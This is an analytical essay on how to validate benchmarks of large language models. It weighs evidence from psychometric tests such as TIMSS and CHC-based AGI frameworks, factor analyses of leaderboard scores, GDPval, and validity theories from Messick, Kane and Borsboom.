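Designers can avoid much of this work by borrowing a test that psychologists have already built and checked. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) uses the eighth-grade mathematics test from TIMSS 2011, an international study of 56 countries and regions. In a typical region, about 4,000 students from 150 randomly chosen schools took part.

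The TIMSS test follows a plan that experts from the participating regions agreed on. It covers number, algebra, geometry, and data and chance, and students must recall, apply and reason in each area. GSM8K has no stated link to a curriculum. Fang and colleagues classify its content as algebra, although many of its problems could equally count as number. Either way, it leaves out geometry and data, which its designers would have noticed if they had started from a school curriculum. More than a third of the 88 TIMSS questions that Fang and colleagues used include a picture or diagram, and a text-only benchmark would have had to drop or rewrite those questions.

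The researchers gave these questions to four models that could read images, including GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4. They marked the answers by hand, using the official rules, and scored them in two ways. The first was the percentage correct, as in most benchmarks. The second used item response theory, which accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. If two test-takers each get two questions right, the one who answered two hard questions has probably shown more ability than the one who answered a hard question and an easy one.

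For a multiple-choice question, the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates people above that difficulty from people below it, and c is the chance that someone with very little ability picks the right option. If c is 0.25, a is 1 and b is 0, a test-taker of average ability (θ = 0) has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and one who is a standard deviation better (θ = 1) has an 88% chance. Fang and colleagues took these values for each question from the TIMSS database and found the θ that best explained each model's answers.

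GPT-4V scored higher than the average student in every region, both by percentage correct and by item response theory. Its lead over South Korea, the best region, was statistically significant by percentage correct (p < 0.01) but not by item response theory (p = 0.24). The same answers would therefore support a headline about superhuman performance only if they were scored by percentage correct.

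Fang and colleagues go too far in saying this result rejects superhuman performance. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and GPT-4V's estimated ability was the highest. The more cautious conclusion is that the test did not provide good evidence of superhuman performance, though the percentages seemed to support it. Even a significant lead would only have put the model above the average South Korean eighth-grader, not above the best ones.

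The experiment provides better evidence about scoring tests than about building them, since both methods used the same well-designed questions. Most rankings hardly changed, although Hungary fell from 11th to 16th. Fang and colleagues had expected similar rankings because the TIMSS designers had already removed poor questions. They predict larger differences for a benchmark with questions of uneven quality, but they did not test one. They say they lacked the resources to develop their own test, and that no existing language-model benchmark measured the same thing as TIMSS.

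A test made for people may not measure the same ability in a model, and better scoring can't fix that. Fang and colleagues accept that this applies to the TIMSS questions, which psychologists checked on students. They argue that a test validated on people is still better than one that nobody has validated, especially for comparing models with people.

### The comparison that is still missing

Neither project shows whether starting from a theory produces a better benchmark. Showing that would require building two benchmarks of the same capability, one from a specification and the other from available data, and comparing how well each predicts outcomes that matter outside the test.

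The personality experiments suggest how to design such a study. The two teams should have the same budget, and each should find or write its own items, because a shared pool would hide any difference in what the teams thought to include. A third benchmark, with items drawn at random from existing benchmarks, would show whether either team's choices helped, like the random strategy in Broughton's study. People outside both teams should choose several outcomes. With only one outcome, a narrow benchmark might win by luck, as a test of achievement striving would if the only outcome were sales.

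For programming, the outcomes might include whether maintainers accept a model's code, whether the code still works after a year of changes by other people, and whether customers get the program they asked for. A benchmark of bug fixes might predict the first quite well but the third badly.

The study would also need many models. If a benchmark's scores correlate at 0.6 with an outcome across 30 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.79. Such a benchmark would be hard to distinguish from one with a correlation of 0.75, although giving both benchmarks to the same models would help somewhat. Models from the same family tend to resemble each other, so 30 models may provide less information than 30 students would.

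Some of the models should have had extra training on tasks like those in each benchmark. Without such training, abilities tend to rise together, and the two benchmarks might predict equally well even if one covered far less. Developers will train on any benchmark that becomes popular, so it is more useful to know which one still predicts the outcomes after that training.

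## Whether a theory of human abilities fits language models

The well-developed theories of mental ability that a benchmark designer could start from all describe people. Freiesleben starts from CHC because it is well supported and keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, but he admits that applying the relations it describes between abilities to language models is "a non-trivial assumption".

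Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) make the opposing case in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They give the example of a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died. They argue that people make a similar "ontological error" when they treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait.

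Test publishers use the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, to choose items and work out how to score them. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so an item that indicates a trait in people may indicate something else in a model, or nothing. The trait itself may not apply to models either. Psychologists define personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and it isn't clear what would count as feeling in a model.

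### Borrowing a theory and borrowing a test

Freiesleben defends only part of what Sühr, Dorner and colleagues attack. He wants to borrow a theory's list of abilities and the relations between them, and he expects designers to check any borrowed test items again on models. Both papers also build on Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks and call for predictions that could fail.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues also care about ordinary language. They consider defining "machine intelligence" as the amount of computation used to train a model, but object that this could badly mislead people, who have clear expectations of "intelligence" from its use for humans. They think a claim that a model has a trait with a human name should make sense within the network of relationships that psychologists have established for that trait in people.

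Freiesleben's main disagreement with Sühr, Dorner and colleagues is about what to assume while the evidence is thin. If reasoning and working memory turned out to be unrelated in models, Freiesleben would first suspect the benchmarks. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues would not have assumed that either human construct applied to models. They also use Denny Borsboom's stricter definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks nobody can yet meet that standard for a language model's reasoning.

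### Questionnaires that lose their structure

Much of the evidence that human tests can fail on models comes from personality questionnaires. Psychologists often describe the answer to one question, X, as

X = α + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ (the loading) is how strongly the trait affects the answer, α is a constant and ε is everything else. A questionnaire has measurement invariance across two groups if respondents with the same level of the trait tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. If λ is different for people and models, a person and a model with equal scores may not have equal levels of the trait.

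Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. Such questionnaires contain opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", so someone who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. The researchers scored this tendency from about 0, for a consistent respondent, to 4, for one who always agrees strongly. About a million people averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

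Each model then completed a newer, 60-item questionnaire 100 times in each of several set-ups, in most of which it played invented characters. People's answers to this questionnaire fall into five groups, one for each trait. No model reproduced these five groups in any set-up.

In the later paper, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues examine one item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people but 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The trait therefore explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

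These models date from 2023, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Running one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people, and the researchers acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The questionnaires show that a test can lose its human structure when models take it, but they don't show that reasoning tests do. A tendency to agree can lead a model to accept two opposite descriptions of itself, but it won't help the model get a number sequence right.

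*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes a test in which the player has to find all the tokens hidden in a set of boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. It tests working memory in people because they have to remember which boxes they have opened. The models had no memory of earlier turns, so the researchers gave them a record of every move. The models then only had to use the information, not remember it.

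Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 without the record and 0.98 with it, so remembering was the hard part for them. Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version even with the record. GPT-5 rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the picture came with a text description that added no information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. A simpler explanation for the GPT-5 result is that the model had trouble reading the picture. In that case, a low score on this test of "working memory" would mostly reflect poor vision, which is rarely why people score low.

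### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to apply CHC to models. It proposes a framework for judging progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The CHC theorist Kevin McGrew co-wrote it, as did Olawale Salaudeen, who also co-wrote the paper calling for an end to human tests.

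The framework divides intelligence into ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and divides those into narrower ones. It specifies tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. The published scores cover two models:

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
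| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now out of date, but their uneven scores are still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person and that a single total hides. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an average that penalises weak areas, which lowers GPT-5's total to about 24%.

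Freiesleben cites this framework as possible evidence that a model can be strong in reasoning but weak in working memory, contrary to the human pattern. But GPT-5 got both points available for working memory with text, and the six points it lost were all on tasks involving sound, images or a mixture of media. GPT-4 also got full marks for text memory, yet scored zero for reasoning. This suggests that the apparent mismatch depends on counting memory for text and memory for images as one ability, which may be right for people but not for models.

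The charge of ontological error is weaker when the framework is used as a checklist of what a system can do. A claim that GPT-5 can't recall yesterday's conversation is true or false whether or not GPT-5 has anything like human memory. The charge is stronger when Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the scores that models lack parts of the "cognitive machinery" that people have.

### One theory, several lists

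Researchers who start from the same theory can still choose different facets. Freiesleben's example divides reasoning into induction, deduction and planning. Hendrycks and colleagues also include theory of mind and adaptation (working out a hidden rule from feedback). These two account for three of their ten points for reasoning, so a benchmark that covered only Freiesleben's three facets would miss 30% of reasoning by their weighting.

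The weights vary even more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC but gives half of its score for generality to sensory and motor abilities, including smell, touch and movement. A text-only system that was perfect at everything else could score no more than 50% for generality. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. CHC can't settle this, because it lists human abilities without specifying which of them an AI needs. Narrower tests based on CHC, such as the audio benchmark *RAIL* (2026), avoid some of these choices by making more limited claims.

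Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, draw more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They also arrive at ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking. None of these is among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten headings, although theory of mind appears under reasoning. DeepMind announced its framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), along with a competition to build the tests for it. Freiesleben recommends this order, theory before tests, and the project should eventually provide evidence on how well it works.

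### Abilities on which people hardly differ

Psychologists derive CHC, a theory of human abilities, mostly from factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If nearly everyone has an ability to the same degree, there are no differences to analyse. The ability won't show up as a factor, so the theory can miss it.

Giving the same answer to the same question may be an ability of this kind. Few people would change their answer to a chemistry question because the options had been reordered, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that reordering can lower models' accuracy on MMLU. On the easier picture version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Consistency matters to anyone who relies on a model, but neither framework includes it among its ten abilities. Hendrycks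 and colleagues suggest rewording questions, but as a way to detect models that have trained on the test.

The borrowed list may also include abilities that matter less for models. Speed counts for as much as reasoning in the AGI framework, and one of its sample tasks is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A person's processing speed is fairly stable and tends to correlate with their other abilities, but a model's speed depends partly on the hardware and on how long its developers let it think. GPT-5, for example, often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, when it is set to reason more carefully. Users may want a fast model, but speed is a poor guide to how well a model reasons.

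Memory is a harder case. Models often make up for poor long-term storage by keeping a lot of text in the context window, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide real weaknesses and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A benchmark should exclude them if it is meant to show that a model remembers as people do. But if it is meant to show that a model can run a month-long project, keeping good notes is a legitimate part of that ability, and a test that banned notes would leave it out.

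### What the scores of many models show

Another approach is to ignore theories of human abilities and infer abilities from models' scores. Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of the DeepMind framework, and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 29 models and 34 tasks. Kearns recounts that they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance (33%) and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The statistical fit was poor, as one would expect with only 29 models.

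In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tested the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities more directly. They assigned the tasks on a public leaderboard to CHC abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and checked whether the scores of 591 language models followed that division. They couldn't get an acceptable fit. The scores instead fit a structure with a general factor behind every test, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

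This is evidence against applying CHC's middle level to models, but it isn't strong. The tests weren't designed to measure CHC abilities, so Ilić and Gignac had to match tests to abilities using task descriptions. The human pattern might be missing from the models, or the tests might have measured too much besides their assigned abilities to reveal it.

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected a model's size, meaning its number of adjustable parameters. To test this, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models that closed in March 2025. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell only to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

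An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Size explained about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which differs from the ordinary analysis in two ways. It lets size influence each capability directly, so that a model with n parameters has capabilities equal to

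w log n + residual,

where w is how strongly size affects each one. It also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows, instead of a straight line. To fit the curve, Kearns converted each score, B, using the logarithm of (B − c)/(1 − B), where c is the score from guessing. On a four-option test, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts for more than two and a half times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

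| Analysis | Error of fit (RMSEA, lower is better) | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that adding size shows the dominant factor is illusory. But the table suggests that the curve split that factor, since the shares are almost the same with and without size. The version without size also has the better absolute fit. The version with size does better on two indices that weigh fit against complexity, which shows that size helps explain the scores, but not that the dominant factor was only size.

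The general factor may still exist. All three new factors rise with model size, so they probably correlate with one another, and one could place a general factor above them, as CHC does with *g*. The factors begin to rise at different sizes. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and the third covers tasks with many steps, on which only the largest models do well. The factors may therefore reflect how hard the tasks are as well as what kind of ability each task needs.

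Kearns also tested prediction by holding out one task at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to predict the highest 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that does not account for measurement error and 3.56 for model size alone. The structured model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference came from a single task, on the order of events in time.

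The sample is also limited because the tasks were all multiple-choice and the models are now old. Many of the 4,395 models were variants of a few originals, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Still, two findings fit well with earlier work. Scores on quite different tasks rise together, and model size is an important reason.

However, if larger models are better at most things, size may be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for it, just as exercise makes people stronger but is not the same thing as strength. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues think anyone who claims to measure machine intelligence needs to show how it differs from the amount of training computation, and correlations between benchmarks can't show that.

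### How size hides a missing facet

Whatever its cause, a dominant general factor makes it hard to use correlations to check a benchmark. If two abilities have nothing in common except that size explains half of the variance in each, they will still correlate at 0.5 (√0.5 × √0.5) among models of many sizes. Freiesleben's network predicts no correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence, so a correlation produced by size would count as discriminant evidence against the benchmarks even if both measured their abilities perfectly.

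Differences in model size also hide a benchmark's omissions. Suppose a construct has five facets that correlate only because of model size, and a benchmark covers two of them. On a leaderboard with models of many sizes, every pair of facets correlates at 0.5, and by the earlier formula the benchmark correlates at 0.89 with the full construct. Among models of the same size, the facets are unrelated and the correlation is only 0.63. The benchmark would look nearly complete to researchers who validated it on the whole leaderboard, but it would be a much worse guide for a company choosing between two models of similar size.

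Designers can reduce this problem by comparing models of equal size or by removing the effect of size statistically, as Kearns did with the task correlations. This is difficult for the leading commercial models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Controlling for size also doesn't account for other reasons why scores rise together, such as the amount and quality of the training data.

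### What a network for models would have to establish

Researchers have to decide what counts as one model before they can estimate how abilities in models relate to each other. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues list this among the open problems. The unit might be a set of weights, those weights with particular instructions and settings, or a single run. The choice affects which population a sample should represent.

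The relations also have to hold across different kinds of model. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. A developer who trains a model on legal texts can raise its total score without making it generally more capable. The same score then reflects different abilities in that model and in one without the extra training. Designers would have to check for measurement invariance between models as well as between models and people.

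Researchers have a great advantage over psychologists because they can change a model and see what happens. If a theory treats induction and deduction as parts of one ability, designers can predict that training on induction will improve deduction, and check this on a model of fixed size. If deduction doesn't improve, the correlation between the two on leaderboards may have come from model size or shared training data. The result would be much stronger evidence than another correlation, although a single failure could also mean that the training was too narrow.

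Time is a bigger obstacle. In 1974, psychologists proposed that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues trace the evidence for the distinction through studies published as late as 1999. Developers replace language models within months, so a network estimated from last year's models would have to correctly predict how this year's models behave before anyone could rely on it to interpret a new score.

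Sühr, Samadi and colleagues say the network could also be "a completely different space" from the human one, perhaps with no constructs in common. Designers might then find that a real and stable ability underlies models' scores on logic puzzles but has no connection with planning or following a legal argument. That ability would be worth measuring, but without those connections they should not call it reasoning.

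## Other ways to guard against a test that is too narrow

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have suggested several ways for designers to guard against a narrow test without committing to a theory of reasoning or starting from a nomological network. Many of them have the designer claim less about the model, which leaves fewer facets for the test to cover. Whether this helps depends on what people want to know.

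### Sampling a defined kind of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies content validation to office work by defining a universe of tasks and sampling from it. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. To identify computer-based occupations, they had GPT-4o label every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by their importance, relevance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

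The researchers then asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task involves making a product, such as a spreadsheet or slides, and often comes with reference files. The professionals matched their requests to O*NET's task lists to keep the coverage broad. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and 220 of them are public. To score a model on the public tasks, other professionals compare its product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the 2025 tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. A result like this is informative even if nobody knows which mental abilities the tasks require.

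GDPval still leaves out a lot of the work in these occupations. Under the 60% rule, up to 40% of an occupation's work may not be digital, and no task covers that part. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded work that involves communicating with other people, using proprietary software, handling personal data or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The tasks come with full instructions, whereas professionals often have to work out what a client needs. The researchers tested the effect of this by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, on average, removing details such as where to find figures in the files. GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

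The size of the gap depends on how finely one divides the work. By the researchers' count, the public tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 broad activities (63%), but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks (14%). Reviewers gave the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but they could only rate tasks that someone had submitted. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* makes a related, more general objection that content validation relies on the judgment of experts who sometimes have a stake in the test.

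A test's scoring can also be too narrow. In the GDPval task that Hua and colleagues examined, the grant-risk tool has to work for every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide includes no check for this. Experts who compare whole products may notice if a tool fails for some types of applicant.

A defender of the network could accept all of GDPval's results and still ask what they imply about the other 1,262 tasks. Statistics alone can't answer this, because the 208 tested tasks are not a random sample. The professionals chose which work to submit, and probably favoured projects that fit into a few files. Generalising from the results therefore requires a reason to think that the untested tasks need the same abilities as the tested ones, and a network describes this kind of relation.

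### Judging a test by what it predicts

Designers can also ignore coverage and ask only whether scores predict an outcome that matters, as psychologists did when they chose questionnaire items by criterion keying. A US court case shows why this can be the right standard. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) describes how the Duke Power Company used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the tests put Black employees at a disadvantage and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. The court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", so showing that the tests covered every facet of intelligence would not have helped the company.

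For someone who wants a model for one job, a narrow test that predicts success in that job is better than a complete test of reasoning that doesn't. But the measure of success may also be too narrow. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the risks to predictive evidence. Suppose a company judges coding models by how many bug reports they close in a week. A benchmark could predict that number perfectly without revealing that the models' code is impossible to maintain.

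Prediction also depends on a stable link between score and outcome. Training aimed at a benchmark can break that link, so a company that knows only the correlation has to check it again for each new generation of models. If rechecking is cheap, as it would be for sorting insurance claims, the company hardly needs the benchmark. Predictive evidence is most valuable when the outcome is slow or expensive to observe, such as whether code still works a year later, but that is also when rechecking is hardest. Freiesleben could fairly reply that a theory of why the test predicts the outcome would help the company guess when the test will stop predicting it.

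### Arguing for one use at a time

The psychometrician Michael Kane turned Messick's view that validity is a property of interpretations into a procedure. The tester writes out every assumption between the score and the decision, then collects evidence on the doubtful ones. Shepard describes Kane's example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or remedial algebra. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test represents the necessary skills well, and that the remedial course teaches them. It also assumes that students with high scores would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. This last assumption is easy to overlook, but if everyone benefited from the remedial course, the college would have no reason to divide the students.

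A test that is too narrow violates the assumption that it represents the skills being measured, and how much this matters depends on the test's intended use. Shepard imagines a reading test that covers phonics and vocabulary but not comprehension. It would be a bad way to compare phonics-only teaching with other methods, because it leaves out comprehension, which phonics-only teaching might neglect. The same test might be adequate for finding children who can't sound out words.

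This approach can reveal gaps in a benchmark without a theory of the construct. Suppose a bank wants to use GSM8K scores to choose a model to answer customers' questions about loans. It has to assume that the questions need arithmetic similar to GSM8K's, that the model can find the relevant numbers in a rambling message, and that customers will understand the answer. The bank doesn't need to define mathematical reasoning to see that GSM8K tests neither of the last two.

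Freiesleben thinks the inferential account, his name for Messick and Kane's approach, makes validity too broad, because it includes the practical and ethical consequences of using a test and no longer makes clear where anyone shows that the test measures the construct. He also thinks it gives researchers little help in working out what the construct is.

Shepard has a good answer to the first objection. Writing out the argument shows which claims matter most, and testers who can run only one or two studies should investigate those claims rather than collect whatever data are easiest to get. The second objection is more convincing. Anyone can list "this benchmark represents reasoning well" as an assumption, but the procedure doesn't specify what reasoning includes.

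According to Freiesleben, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs. An observable attribute is roughly how well someone performs a describable kind of task, such as the algebra used in a calculus course. A theoretical construct gets its meaning from a theory, and Kane notes that inferences about one typically require a nomological network. Freiesleben and Kane therefore seem to agree that inferences about reasoning typically require a network, and Freiesleben mentions proposals to treat their accounts as complementary. They differ mainly in emphasis. Freiesleben is writing about broad capabilities, and his case for the network is much weaker for the many benchmarks where a claim about an observable attribute could be enough.

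### Requiring the construct to be a real cause

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets out the strict causal standard mentioned earlier, that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury.

They object that a network gives a word a meaning but doesn't show that the word refers to anything. Correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size", they write, in a line Freiesleben quotes. Language models support this objection well. Nearly all scores rise with model size, so a network could correctly predict that reasoning and working memory correlate even if neither existed as a distinct ability in the models.

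Under the causal standard, a test that leaves out some facets of a construct may still measure it. Suppose a reasoning test contains only deduction problems. If a single ability drives both deduction and planning, the test can measure that ability without any planning problems, just as a thermometer in one corner can measure the temperature of a well-mixed room. But if deduction and planning are separate abilities that we group under the name "reasoning", the test measures only deduction. Coverage therefore matters most when a construct is a collection of separate things, and causal evidence could show whether a construct is such a collection.

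Researchers can look for such evidence inside a language model by finding a mechanism, weakening it, and testing whether the model gets worse at deduction, planning and legal argument but not at unrelated tasks such as recalling capital cities. Correlations across models can't provide this evidence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a statistical model of differences between individuals doesn't support causal conclusions about any one individual. Experiments on the inside of a single language model could support such conclusions about that model.

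Freiesleben's main reply is that interpretability research has so far found mechanisms mostly for narrow behaviours. He also doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. A strict realist could respond that we should stop attributing a capability to models until someone finds it. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, since talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. A more relaxed realist could say that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour, but this adds little to a network of correlations, because a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another.

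These are good reasons not to make benchmarks wait for causal evidence, but they don't show that such evidence is unnecessary. The experiment described above gives a fairly clear meaning to the claim that a model has a general reasoning ability. A successful result would also strengthen a network by replacing an expected correlation with a known cause.

Borsboom and colleagues accept that a test can meet their causal definition of validity and still be biased, unreliable or a poor predictor. Shepard points out that scores often have several causes, such as intelligence and practice on similar questions, and that the causal definition doesn't deal with this. Someone who proved that reasoning affects GSM8K scores would still need to know how much of a particular score came from memorised answers.

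### Claiming only a ranking

Moritz Hardt, who studies machine-learning benchmarks, makes a more modest defence of them, arguing that a benchmark may measure a model's capability poorly and still show which of two models is better. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Salaudeen and colleagues also cite work by Hardt and others as evidence that methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to improve results on a new real-world task.

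But as the earlier example of three models showed, a test can rank models wrongly when it leaves out facets on which they differ. We can work out how often from the correlation, ρ, between test scores and the full construct. If we pick two models at random, the differences between their test scores and between their construct scores also correlate at ρ. When both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the two differences have the same sign, so that the test ranks the models correctly, is

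1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

In the earlier illustration, where only model size linked the five facets, a test of two facets correlated at 0.89 with the construct across models of many sizes and would rank 85% of pairs of models correctly. Among models of equal size, the correlation was 0.63 and the test would rank 72% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did best on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs, but GPT-5 did better on plain text. GPT-5 would probably have come first on a version limited to plain text, although the text tasks also came from a different mix of occupations.

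Differences in training data are another reason for caution in applying the ImageNet result to language models. Researchers usually trained the ImageNet models on the same photographs, so no model had a special advantage. Language models learn from different data, and developers may train some of them for a particular benchmark. This may be one reason why models' rankings on MedQA, the medical exam, were almost unrelated to their rankings on real hospital cases. Giving every model the same practice before the test would make the comparison fairer, but it would not add any facets the test is missing.

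Ranking models also doesn't remove the need to say what they are being ranked on. A fair sample of issues is enough to show that model A resolves more Python issues than model B, but whether model A is a better reasoner depends on what reasoning includes, just as a claim about a single model's reasoning does.

### Finding the structure afterwards

Jiang and colleagues want researchers to publish how each model did on each benchmark item, so that others can find out what the items measure. Their repository, OpenEval, has more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over eight million responses. A designer could search such a collection for groups of items on which the same models tend to succeed, and decide afterwards what abilities the groups reflect.

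One of their analyses uses 1,000 items meant to test basic deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. If the items tested only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter. But the items fell into three groups, largely according to the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse". Some of the differences between models therefore seem to reflect which animals they tend to name, which no theory of deduction would have led anyone to expect.

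Their analysis of MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, comes closer to finding facets. The four main factors span school subjects. One involved multi-step formal problems, and the others involved recall, understanding concepts, and applying knowledge to cases. The researchers expected the formal-problem factor to correlate with scores on two other difficult tests, and the results broadly matched this prediction. They call these findings descriptive, not definitive.

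This method could reveal that a benchmark covers only two of the groups in a much larger pool. But it can't find a facet that the whole pool lacks, and most of the pool comes from existing benchmarks whose designers wanted answers that are easy to check. It also can't group items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because those items don't separate the models. A skill that no current model has could therefore be in the pool without forming a group.

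Someone also has to interpret the groups. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 read the 100 most typical items for each factor and suggested a label, which the researchers then revised. Statistics can show that the items about applying knowledge belong together, but not whether applying knowledge is part of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues would probably accept this, since they criticize current benchmarks for not making their intended constructs explicit. Their proposal is better suited to checking and improving a theory than to replacing one.

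### Which claims need a network

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a practical way to decide how much theory a claim needs. They first ask whether the claim is about a construct or about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a textbook's algebra questions. If the claim is about something directly measurable, they ask whether the benchmark measured it. If the benchmark measured something else, they ask whether direct evidence links the two or whether the argument has to rely on a construct.

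They apply this to GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The evidence needed for four claims based on the same score can be set out like this:

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Evidence that would support it | Network needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer new questions of the same kind | A fair sample of topics, and similar results in other settings | No |
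| The model will do well on PhD qualifying exams | Results showing that GPQA scores predict exam results | No |
| The model will diagnose patients accurately | Results showing that GPQA scores predict correct diagnoses or, failing that, a theory linking scientific and medical reasoning | Only without direct evidence |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Coverage of reasoning's facets, and the expected relations with other abilities | Yes |

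Reasoning, intelligence and theory of mind need a network because none of them has an agreed list of tasks or a single outcome that proves it. A claim such as "this model produces financial spreadsheets that experts prefer to a colleague's" needs a clear description of the spreadsheets and a fair sample of them.

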